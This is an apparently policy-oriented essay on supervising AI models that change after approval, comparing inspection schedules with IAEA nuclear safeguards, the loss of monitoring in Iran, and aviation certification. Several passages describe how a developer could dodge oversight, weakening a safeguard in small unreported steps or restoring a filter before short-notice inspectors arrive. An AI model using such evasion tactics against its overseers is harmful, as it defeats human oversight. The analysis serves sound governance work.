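# One-Time Approval or Continuous Oversight: How an International AI Agency Could Supervise Models That Keep Changing

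## What it means to approve a model that keeps changing

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set safety standards for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and check whether companies and governments meet them. Most proposals borrow from an older institution, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some borrow instead from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for air travel.

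As Wasil observes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), proposals for an international AI agency would generally have it make sure that AI development is safe, set and monitor standards, and see that the benefits reach the whole world. Some would also have it track advanced computer chips the way the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil is wary of copying the whole nuclear model. The IAEA investigates and reports but cannot punish anybody, and serious cases go to the UN Security Council, where one permanent member can block a response. Even before enforcement, a finding may stop being true soon after the inspectors leave, and this problem is worse for software than for uranium. A company can alter an AI model within days of a check, and its customers will go on calling the model by the same name.

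### Four ways to time oversight

Any overseer has to decide when to look, and there are four basic ways to do it.

- Point-in-time approval is a decision that a system is acceptable, based on its state when the examiners looked at it.
- Periodic inspection means checks on a schedule, with no view of what happens between them. New York City's rules on AI hiring tools come close to this: employers must commission an independent bias audit, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year, as Facchini notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026).
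- An event trigger is an occurrence, defined in advance, that obliges a review. It could be a release, an incident or a rise in capability. The international chemical weapons inspectorate has something similar in its "challenge inspection", which it can launch within 12 hours of notification when a state comes under suspicion.
- Continuous oversight is standing access or monitoring that lets an overseer see changes as they happen. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with roughly the access of an employee, is one form of it.

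In practice, periodic visits, event triggers and continuous oversight differ most in detection delay, the time between a change or violation and the moment the overseer learns of it. With yearly visits, a change made at a random time goes unseen for six months on average and a year at worst, assuming the inspectors spot it when they arrive. An event trigger can cut the delay to days if somebody reports the event, and continuous oversight can cut it to hours if the overseer is watching the right part of the system. Nuclear inspectors tie the interval between visits to conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The corresponding quantity for an AI model is much less clear.

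An overseer can also combine these methods. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose deep periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. They also propose reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change from day to day, such as a system's configuration.

### What can change after approval

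People speak of "the model" as one object, but a developer can change several parts of it separately.

The most obvious part is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine what it can do. New weights usually arrive as a new product with a new name, but not always. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers whose software still used the old name got a different model. Facchini reports that Google disclosed this in a changelog but that the model's responses did not mention it.

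A developer can also rewrite a model's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, at any time without changing the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the prompts for its consumer apps, and Willison, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), keeps a public history of them. Anthropic changed the prompt for Opus 4 twice without giving the model a new version number, and changed the one for Haiku 4.5 about three months after the model's release. The published text is also incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation, it described detailed rules that are not in the public version. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the published prompt does not mention the tool for ending conversations at all.

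Such revisions can be large. The Decoder reported that Anthropic cut 80 percent of the system prompt for its programming tool, Claude Code, because its staff had found that newer models worked better with less direction. Revisions can also go unannounced. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, but the instructions it publishes for that model mention Fable 5.2, a model from November, so it must have revised them after the release.

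A model's tools determine what it can do in the world with the abilities it has. On 19 August 2026 Anthropic launched a tool that lets a model operate a web browser, and made it available to models already on sale, including Opus 4.8, which was 83 days old. An examiner who had tested Opus 4.8 at its launch in May would have tested it without that tool. Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps record that on 20 November it also began to offer business customers "computer use", which lets Claude see a user's screen and work in desktop programs.

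An inspector would probably care most about safety filters, which are largely separate from the model's weights. A filter checks requests and responses and blocks or diverts the dangerous ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it diverted queries on some topics to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 became unavailable three days later and returned on 1 July with a new safety filter and the same weights. Facchini reconstructs this sequence from Anthropic's documents. An inspector who compared the weights from before and after would have found no difference. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes those two products as one model with different levels of safeguards, and only approved customers can use the less restricted one.

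A last kind of change never reaches customers. Internal use is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before its public release. While training a new model, the developer saves checkpoints, or intermediate versions of the weights, and can use any of them internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should cover internal use too, since a model can do harm without appearing in a public product.

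### Do models change weekly?

The claim that AI models change every week is a convenient shorthand, and Anthropic's record is public enough to test it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give these launch dates, leaving aside the restricted Mythos versions that came out alongside the Fable ones:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Days since the previous launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | – |
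| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 33 |

That is eight launches in 153 days, or about one every three weeks. The launches span four product lines, and each line has new releases less often. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days and Fable 5.1 after 69. Recent Opus models launched six to nearly nine weeks apart, while Haiku 4.5 lasted about a year. One company is a small sample, but Google's two Flash models mentioned above came out only 20 days apart.

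Smaller changes come much more often. Between 9 June and 9 November the same notes carry 60 dated entries, about one every two and a half days. Most concern billing, access keys or software kits for programmers and would not interest a safety inspector. A few would, such as the browser tool and a rule Anthropic introduced on 7 October to reduce the risk of data theft. The rule stops some Claude agents from fetching web addresses that have not already come up in the session. Since 17 November, users of the Claude desktop program have been able to choose a channel that brings a new version about once a day, though the default channel updates less often.

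So "weekly" overstates how often developers release new weights and, if anything, understates how often they change everything around the weights, such as prompts and filters. Those other changes are harder to oversee because developers publicize new models heavily but may revise a prompt or a filter with only a line in a changelog, or with no notice at all.

### The case against a single approval

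The argument that one approval is not enough has four premises:

1. An approval covers one state of a system, the one the examiners saw.
2. The developer changes that state before the next check.
3. A change can undo what the examiners found.
4. Harm can follow before the next check.

If all four hold, nobody can rely on the approval alone for the whole period until the next check.

Few would dispute that an approval covers one state of a model, but regulators can choose how broadly to define that state. They might issue a process licence, which approves a developer's way of working instead of a particular product. Or they might attach conditions, as Brundage and colleagues prefer, so that each finding lists the assumptions behind it and lapses automatically once one of them fails. In the expert judgement of Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some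 respects within days or weeks. Automatic lapsing still depends on somebody noticing that an assumption has failed.

Whether a system changes before its next check depends on the interval between checks. At Anthropic's recent pace, about sixteen new models would appear between two yearly visits. Four of the six firms whose documents Facchini examined offer customers a fixed version, but even the strongest of these commitments, Anthropic's, doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

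Facchini's study, dated November 2026, bears most directly on the premise that a change to a model can undo a finding about it. Facchini set up a mock venture capital fund in which each language model read a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's university and name varied, with the name signalling gender and origin. Combining 36 names with two levels of university prestige and three countries gave 216 founders. Each model judged each founder 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025, exactly a year later, and a third time on 18 and 19 October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

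Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route. Its behaviour had changed, even though the prompts were identical to the last byte. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 standard deviations of the amount invested in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026. A preference for French over white American names, worth 0.30 standard deviations in the first round, had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). Facchini repeated the run five weeks later and detected no further change.

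This evidence has limits. No single effect passed the stricter statistical test, which treats the 36 names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample and corrects for testing nine effects at once. Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed the way it served the model, and the 2025 responses have no record of which model produced them. Facchini also chose the theory after seeing the first two rounds, and so treats the results as a check on whether the data fit it.

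The replacements for the retired models show a different problem. The models favoured founders from elite universities in all sixteen runs, but the form of the bias changed. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave the elite founders it funded about 30,400 euros more than the others it funded, while its successor gave them only about 9,400 euros more. An auditor who tracked amounts would have reported progress, even though the gap in the share of founders who got any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. The two measurements were a year apart, so the effect of the new model is hard to separate from the effect of time. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in only five weeks under an unchanged name, although with a single repeat Facchini could not rule out noise.

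The study examined fairness audits and did not test safeguards against dangerous misuse, so we can infer little from its effect sizes about, for example, a filter on requests for help with cyberattacks. Facchini's explanation may carry over better. It holds that a bias from similar training data is shared by a whole class of models and outlasts any one of them, while a measurement of that bias applies to one model on one date. A filter is part of one company's product, and nothing shared across the class would keep it in place if the company edited it. A finding about a filter would therefore probably go out of date faster than a finding about a shared bias. This extends the theory beyond the study, which covers only shared bias in models that an outside provider controls.

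A second difference is that Facchini's auditors stand in for customers, who cannot see when the seller changes the product, while an international agency would deal with the developer, who knows when the model changes. The agency would have to make the developer report those changes, and voluntary notice has a poor record. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice for retiring a model, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised customers six months and gave three.

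The last premise, that harm can occur before the next check, applies much more to some harms than to others. A biased investment tool does its damage gradually, so a yearly audit might catch it in time to limit the harm. A cyberattack can do its damage much faster. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. If a later update weakened those safeguards, attackers could exploit the gap as soon as they found it. This reasoning relies on the developer's own description of the risk, not on a record of actual harm.

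I find the argument convincing against approval alone, but it does not establish that an overseer must sit inside the company.

More frequent visits would shorten the time a change can go unnoticed. An event trigger would do the same if developers reported their changes honestly. A process licence would widen what the approval covers.

Each of these remedies needs a rule for which changes are material, meaning large enough that nobody can still rely on the earlier approval or finding. If each of Anthropic's 60 entries had triggered a review, inspectors would have spent most of the autumn reviewing billing changes. The developer is normally the first to know of a change and has an interest in judging it immaterial. Many changes are also repairs, which a rule that delayed every update would hold back. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), for instance, reports a lower rate of undesirable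 behaviour than in the model's predecessor.

### An invented case, counted in days

Regimes as different as nuclear safeguards and software regulation are easier to compare if they all face the same made-up case:

- On day 0 an overseer approves model A and the developer releases it. The developer then updates it every week.
- On day 42 the sixth update weakens a safeguard.
- On day 70 the developer starts internal use of a stronger model, B.
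- On day 140 the developer releases B.

The weekly updates represent changes to prompts, tools, filters and occasionally weights. The overseer gets 140 days between the two releases, which is generous, since Anthropic replaced each of its last two Fable models within 84 days.

For any regime, it matters how soon after day 42 the overseer learns that the safeguard is weaker, and how soon after day 70 it learns that the developer is using B internally. Under a single approval with no later check, the overseer never learns of the weaker safeguard unless someone outside finds it. It learns of B on day 140, when B goes on sale and the developer has already been using it for ten weeks. An overseer that visits once a year arrives on day 365, which is 323 days after the safeguard weakened and 225 days after B went on sale.

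## Nuclear safeguards: inspection intervals set by how fast a bomb could be made

The yearly inspection in the invented case is an arbitrary interval, whereas the IAEA sets its intervals to catch a diversion before the conversion time runs out. Diversion means taking nuclear material out of declared peaceful use, and safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the agency uses to try to catch it. An AI overseer would also have to match the frequency of its checks to how quickly harm could occur, so the nuclear method is worth following in detail.

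### How the IAEA decides how often to look

The IAEA (2002) explained its method in the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary. It works in four steps:

1. Decide how much material matters. A significant quantity is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. For low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, it is 75 kg of the isotope.
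2. Estimate the conversion time for each form of the material. The clock stops when the state has finished metal components. Transporting the material and assembling the device do not count.
3. Set the detection time, the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. It should roughly match the conversion time.
4. Turn the detection time into a timeliness goal, which determines how often inspectors come.

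| Form of the material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides, and unused mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency bases its conversion times on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has every workshop it needs, has practised by making dummy components from a substitute material, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. A less prepared state would need longer. The agency could inspect less often in a state where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

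Inspectors decide how thoroughly to check separately from how often to visit. When they plan how many items to measure, they aim for either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of detecting that a given amount is missing, and they usually hold the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent or less. They also have to consider both abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity within a short time, and protracted diversion, in which it removes a little at a time between one full stocktaking and the next. Frequent short visits help detect abrupt diversion. Inspectors detect protracted diversion, if at all, from the material balance, which compares the stock they measure with the stock that should be there according to the books.

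The IAEA has since moved away from a single timetable. The 2022 edition of its glossary (IAEA, 2022) keeps the significant quantities and conversion times but redefines detection time as the time available to notice a step on a state's path to a weapon. Its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer has an entry for the goals of one month, three months and one year. Analysts now work out the plausible routes by which a particular state could obtain weapon material, and set the frequency and intensity of checks along each route. They consider six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation and the agency's past experience there.

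This change came about because the agency learned in the 1990s that some states under full safeguards, most famously Iraq, had undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations. Inspectors had been concentrating on the material that states declared. The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

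### Goals longer than the conversion time

With the inspection interval in the first row of the table, a state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish bomb components about three weeks before the inspectors came back.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found this puzzling. He checked the estimate of 7–10 days against the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. From the dates on which uranium left the Oak Ridge enrichment works, he calculated that Los Alamos must have made the last components in nine days or less. The estimate therefore seemed about right to him, and the one-month goal too long. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goals are set at the slow end of the range of conversion times, so a fast state could finish before those ran out too. Cochran recommended setting every goal at the fast end.

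He also disputed some of the inputs. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group he had worked with on the question, had argued for cutting the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. He argued too that conversion time depends on what else a state owns. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used fuel, and its operators cannot measure the flow of plutonium perfectly. A pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year, about one percent of it plutonium, processes some 800 kg of plutonium. A measurement error of 0.5 to 1 percent is 4 to 8 kg, so up to a full significant quantity could go missing each year within the margin of error. Some commercial plants are ten times as large.

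In the IAEA's defence, conversion time applies to a state that has prepared everything in advance, and monthly visits might well be frequent enough for one that has not. The advisory group that proposed the values in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines for planning, not requirements. By Cochran's account, limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than even these goals required.

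Cochran's most serious objection would apply however often inspectors visited. Even if they noticed a diversion of metal immediately, the state would be little more than a week from finished components. That would be too little time for the agency's staff to write a report or for its board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. He therefore wanted to bar states without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity of such material, and from running enrichment plants or reprocessing fuel, even on a small scale. The equivalent for AI would be to require permission before a dangerous step, because even a prompt report afterwards would leave no time to act.

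### How long a violation goes unseen

If inspectors visit every T days and a violation begins at a random time and continues, the next visit comes T/2 days later on average and T days later at worst. Yearly visits therefore leave a change unseen for six months on average.

Now suppose that each visit detects the violation with probability q. On average it takes 1/q visits to find it. The wait for the first visit is T/2 on average, and each later visit adds a full interval, so the mean wait is:

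T/2 + (1/q − 1)T = T(1/q − 1/2)

With monthly visits and a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation at each visit, the mean wait until detection is 18 days. If the chance is only 20 percent, the mean wait is 135 days. With visits every 91 days and a 90 percent chance, it is 56 days, so four thorough visits a year detect violations sooner on average than twelve superficial ones. The gap is probably wider in practice, because the formula treats visits as independent, and an inspector who misses a well-hidden violation in March may miss it in April for the same reason.

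A violator who knows the inspection timetable can choose when to start. If visits come every 30 days and a violation lasts 14 days, the violator can begin just after one visit and finish well before the next, so even thorough inspectors will never see it.

Random visits take away that option. If they average one every 30 days and are independent of one another, the chance that at least one falls within a particular 14 days, and so catches the violation, is 1 − e^(−14/30), or about 37 percent. To catch it nine times out of ten, inspectors would need to average one random visit about every six days.

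Random visits averaging one a month take 30 days on average to find a violation that continues indefinitely, twice as long as fixed monthly visits, because a violation is more likely to begin during one of the long gaps. Fixed visits are also more likely to catch a careless violator. A 14-day lapse that starts at a random time has a 47 percent chance of overlapping a fixed monthly visit, compared with 37 percent for random visits. An AI overseer would need to worry about both careless and calculating developers, which is a reason to combine fixed and random visits.

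In the invented case, the safeguard weakens on day 42 and internal use of model B begins on day 70. Fixed visits that always find what is there would give these results:

| Interval between visits | Overseer learns of the weaker safeguard | Overseer learns of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | Day 365, after 323 days | Day 365, after 295 days |
| 91 days | Day 91, after 49 days | Day 91, after 21 days |
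| 30 days | Day 60, after 18 days | Day 90, after 20 days |

Going from yearly to quarterly visits makes a large difference, because the overseer would know about B roughly seven weeks before its release on day 140. With monthly visits instead of quarterly ones, the overseer would learn about the safeguard another month sooner, but about B hardly any sooner.

The table also assumes that every inspection finds the weaker safeguard. If each monthly inspection had only a 20 percent chance of finding it, the overseer would take 138 days on average to find it. The overseer would have a 49 percent chance of finding it by the time B went on sale.

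### Between the visits

Judging by recent figures, visits alone could support little of the IAEA's work. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states. That averages a little over two per location, although the effort is spread very unevenly. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or about 11 days per location.

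The agency therefore uses several methods to cover the rest of the year. After measuring a container of plutonium, inspectors can seal it and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact when they return and the recording is complete, they have good evidence that the contents have not changed. The agency calls this unbroken chain of evidence continuity of knowledge. A seal that is lost, damaged, or removed by somebody outside the agency is an example of an anomaly, the IAEA's term for a condition that might result from diversion or that prevents inspectors from ruling it out.

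Some instruments run unattended and send their readings to the agency remotely. By mid-2022 this was routine at reactors in the Netherlands, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2022). The same report lists short-notice checks on inventory changes at two plants in Kazakhstan.

Under the additional protocol, inspectors can also enter a location within 24 hours of giving notice, and sometimes within two. They used this access 183 times in 2018, out of 3,011 field verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

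Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, pointed out that the operator of an enrichment plant could understate its capacity and run undeclared uranium through it after the inspectors' monthly visit. This is the 14-day violation from the arithmetic above. Inspections of the centrifuge halls therefore include an element of surprise. Since 1995 inspectors have also sampled surfaces for stray particles. A plant can hardly avoid releasing these, so traces of highly enriched uranium remain after production has stopped. Miller warned that sampling would not reveal extra production of low-enriched uranium.

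Short-notice inspections would work less well for software. A developer with two hours' notice could restore a weakened filter long before inspectors arrived, and the only traces would be in logs that the developer keeps.

States also have to declare changes. Under the 2022 glossary, a state gives the IAEA preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build it. It sends an updated design questionnaire when it plans a modification that matters for safeguards, or when it significantly changes the facility's design or operation. The agency can then revise its methods, as it did for an Iranian plant that produced highly enriched uranium and a laboratory that turned low-enriched uranium into metal. Failing to report a significant change is another anomaly.

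This combines an event trigger with a rule about which changes are material. It is more practical for nuclear plants than for AI models, because rebuilding part of an enrichment plant is slow and visible, while a developer can revise a prompt in an afternoon. Still, the principle of declaring a change before making it can also apply to things that aren't physical.

Each year the agency uses its evidence to draw a conclusion about each state. For 2024 it did so for 175 of the 190 states, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The other 15 operate under an old simplified protocol, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, that gives inspectors too little information for a credible conclusion.

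### Losing track of Iran's uranium

All of these methods depend on access, and Iran has shown how quickly a state can withdraw it. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day, as The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and Iran stopped letting inspectors into them.

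Iran's declarations also stopped, and by 3 September 2025 the IAEA had received no accounting reports on any safeguarded facility since the attacks, and no updated design questionnaires (IAEA, 2025). Access had partly recovered by November 2025, when Director General Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's board that Iran had admitted inspectors, with advance notice, to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran but to none of the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025).

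When war broke out again in February 2026, the IAEA halted all its field work in Iran. By early June it had since carried out only a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September but went nowhere else, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

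On 13 November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Inspectors cannot establish the whereabouts or condition of 440.9 kg of it, or of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. The highly enriched uranium is the greater worry because it is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, which cites an IAEA yardstick. This matches a calculation from the significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

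On 19 November, inspectors were still waiting to return to Iran's bombed nuclear sites, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The 2001 goals call for inspectors to check unirradiated highly enriched uranium every month, but they have not seen Iran's stock for about 17 months.

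The agency has not found that Iran diverted any nuclear material, but it can no longer rule diversion out. Seals and cameras support a conclusion only while monitoring is continuous, and inspectors who return after a long gap have to find and measure everything again. They have no earlier measurements from the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and has never let them enter, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

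Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. The agency had been inspecting almost daily, but it still lost sight of the material altogether.

An AI overseer that lost access might recover better in one respect, because it could reconstruct what had changed if the developer had kept its checkpoints and configuration records and nobody had tampered with them. Without such records the gap is permanent, as it was in Facchini's audit of GPT-4.1.

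### What could play the part of conversion time for AI

Miles Brundage, who also led the auditing proposal discussed earlier, supports an IAEA for AI but thinks it could have very little warning time. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* starts from breakout time, the period between a state's decision to build a weapon and the moment it has one. Breakout time includes steps that conversion time leaves out, such as enriching the uranium. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep breakout time at about a year, which would leave time to negotiate in a crisis.

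For AI, Brundage thinks the equivalent time could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important changes, though he allows that the most dangerous activities may take months or more. One of his examples is a company that disables a safety feature because it slows down its effort to automate AI research. He argues that an overseer could find this very difficult to notice, even one that kept good track of the largest data centres.

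His uncertainty is easier to handle if we separate the events that might worry an overseer, since they run on different clocks:

- Weakening a filter takes the developer minutes. After that the only delay is the time outsiders need to find the gap, and there is no equivalent of the Los Alamos record from which to estimate it. An overseer could try to measure it by asking testers to attack a deliberately weakened system and timing them.
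- Internal use of a new model needs no conversion at all, because the developer has the finished product as soon as training ends. The slow stage comes earlier. Training a very large model typically takes weeks or months in a large data centre, which makes it the closest thing in AI to enriching uranium. An overseer who wants warning of model B has to look before day 70.
- Stolen weights are useful to a thief as soon as the thief has copied the file and found enough hardware to run it. Brundage would have inspectors check that nobody is smuggling weights out on thumb drives.

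A schedule of visits might work for the training stage, but it looks hopeless for the filter if the true figure is near the low end of Brundage's range. If serious harm can follow one day after a safeguard weakens, monthly visits in the invented case would discover the change 17 days too late. Even daily visits would use up half of that day on average, before anyone had decided what to do. Cochran's complaint about plutonium metal would then apply much more strongly, and an overseer would have to choose between live monitoring and requiring approval before the change.

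Nuclear conversion times are also more stable than an equivalent figure for AI would be. They depend on chemistry and metalworking, and the IAEA published the same values in 2001 and 2022. The AI figure would depend on what current models can do and how skilled their attackers are. An agency that based its inspection intervals on it would have to re-estimate it with each significant release, which would mean every few weeks at Anthropic's recent pace.

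One part of the nuclear method carries over to AI more easily. A developer could weaken a safeguard in six weekly steps, each too small to report, much as a state might remove plutonium a few grams at a time. An inspector who compared each version only with the previous week's might never object. Comparing every version with the one the overseer approved on day 0 would reveal the accumulated change, much as the material balance can reveal gradual removal of plutonium by covering a longer period than any single visit.

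### Counting chips instead of software

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) takes 24 of the tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each, rather than asking whether the whole institution would transfer. Krawec then assesses how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would want it and how soon it could exist. Three of the tools serve as detailed examples, and the last column below applies them to the invented case.

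| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating of feasibility | What the overseer would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of announcements, papers, leaks and shipping data | High | Model B on day 140, unless news leaks; the weaker safeguard only if somebody publishes it |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers disclose incidents, audits and test results | Medium | Whatever the developer chooses to report |
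| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low | Neither event |

The IAEA's own database takes little work to run. Software gathers news, scientific articles, social media posts and other material twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the results. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build one for AI without permission, which largely explains its high rating. The hardware list is rated low because it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

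These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to set up, and none of the three would reliably have revealed the change on day 42. Krawec's argument for using the tools together is stronger. The IAEA compares states' reports with its inspectors' measurements and information from other sources, so a false declaration has to be consistent with the other evidence to go unnoticed. If a leak contradicted a developer's voluntary report, an AI overseer could have a reason to visit on day 50 instead of waiting until day 60 or 91.

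A deeper objection is that inspectors cannot account for software as they do for nuclear material. The standard safeguards agreement treats material accountancy as the measure "of fundamental importance", with seals and cameras as complements. Accountancy works because removing plutonium leaves less in the stock it came from. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to detect. Software also has no obvious equivalent of a significant quantity, since a thief needs only one copy.

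The usual reply is to count the hardware. Brundage believes that the supply of computing power is easier to monitor than the nuclear supply chain. He points out that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced chips and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines for printing them, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. Large data centres are also more conspicuous than a small centrifuge plant. According to Miller, a secret plant able to produce about one bomb's worth of uranium a year could fit in 500 square metres and draw under 100 kilowatts, whereas Brundage expects each of the largest data centres to cost several billion dollars.

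The reply works well for training. With a reliable count of chips, an overseer would know who could build a model like B, and an undeclared cluster would be a warning sign comparable to an undeclared enrichment plant. The reply gets weaker as the sites get smaller. Brundage considers it feasible to track the ten largest data centres, much harder to track a hundred and harder still to track a thousand. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less hardware, the overseer will have to lower the threshold for counting and track more sites. The dispute over significant quantities shows how contentious such a threshold can be even for plutonium, whose properties do not change.

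An overseer also cannot tell from the chips themselves what they are running. The same machines serve model A before and after day 42, and the developer can switch some of them to model B on day 70 without moving any. Counting hardware therefore helps an overseer find the places to monitor, but it cannot replace that monitoring.

The seal is probably the more useful nuclear precedent for changes to a model already in service. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container but does not measure what is inside. Software has a close equivalent, the cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its fingerprint will almost certainly change. An overseer could record fingerprints of the model's weights, prompt and filter settings on day 0 and automatically receive new ones from then on.

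In the invented case, the overseer would know within hours that something had changed on day 42. But it would also have received alerts for the five earlier weekly updates, and it could not tell from the fingerprints alone that the sixth was the one that mattered. Following nuclear practice, the developer would also have to declare design changes, stating in advance what each update would do. Inspectors would test the updates that touched a safeguard, and an alert with no matching declaration would count as an anomaly.

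Such a system would have two weak points. First, the fingerprints would come from machines that the developer controls, unless the overseer installed its own equipment, as the IAEA does with seals and cameras. Second, the fingerprints would cover only the files on the list. The overseer would get no alert when the developer began using model B on day 70, because it would never have recorded B.

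## Civil aviation: states certify aircraft and ICAO audits the states

Aviation regulators have worked for decades on how to tell which changes matter, a problem that fingerprints do not solve. ICAO sets standards with its 193 member states and audits how well each state's authorities apply them. It does not inspect or certify aircraft. National authorities approve them, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, while in the European Union this is largely the job of the Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

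The Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty, links national certification to international standards. An aircraft on an international flight must carry a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registered it, and other countries must accept that certificate if the rules behind it at least match ICAO's standards. An airliner registered in Kenya can therefore land in Canada without Canadian engineers reviewing its design. A state that cannot meet a standard, or prefers a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference.

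### What a national authority approves

American law splits into several documents what an AI overseer might be tempted to treat as one approval. The last column gives rough equivalents.

| Document | What it covers | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of an aircraft model | The version examined on day 0 |
| Production certificate | The factory's quality system | The way a company runs the model for its customers |
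| Airworthiness certificate | One particular aircraft | One customer's installation |
| Experimental certificate | Flights by an aircraft whose design has no approval yet | Internal use of an unreleased model |
| Airworthiness directive | A compulsory remedy for an unsafe design | An order to fix or withdraw a model |

The production certificate licenses the manufacturing process. Once the FAA is satisfied with the maker's quality system, the maker can build copies without proving the design again for each one. Certifying production separately matters because a good design can still be built badly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found that Boeing's workers had left out the four bolts that should have held it. Model weights copy perfectly, so AI needs this layer less,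 but it still needs it. In aviation terms, the unexplained change in GPT-4.1 could have been either a design fault or a production fault.

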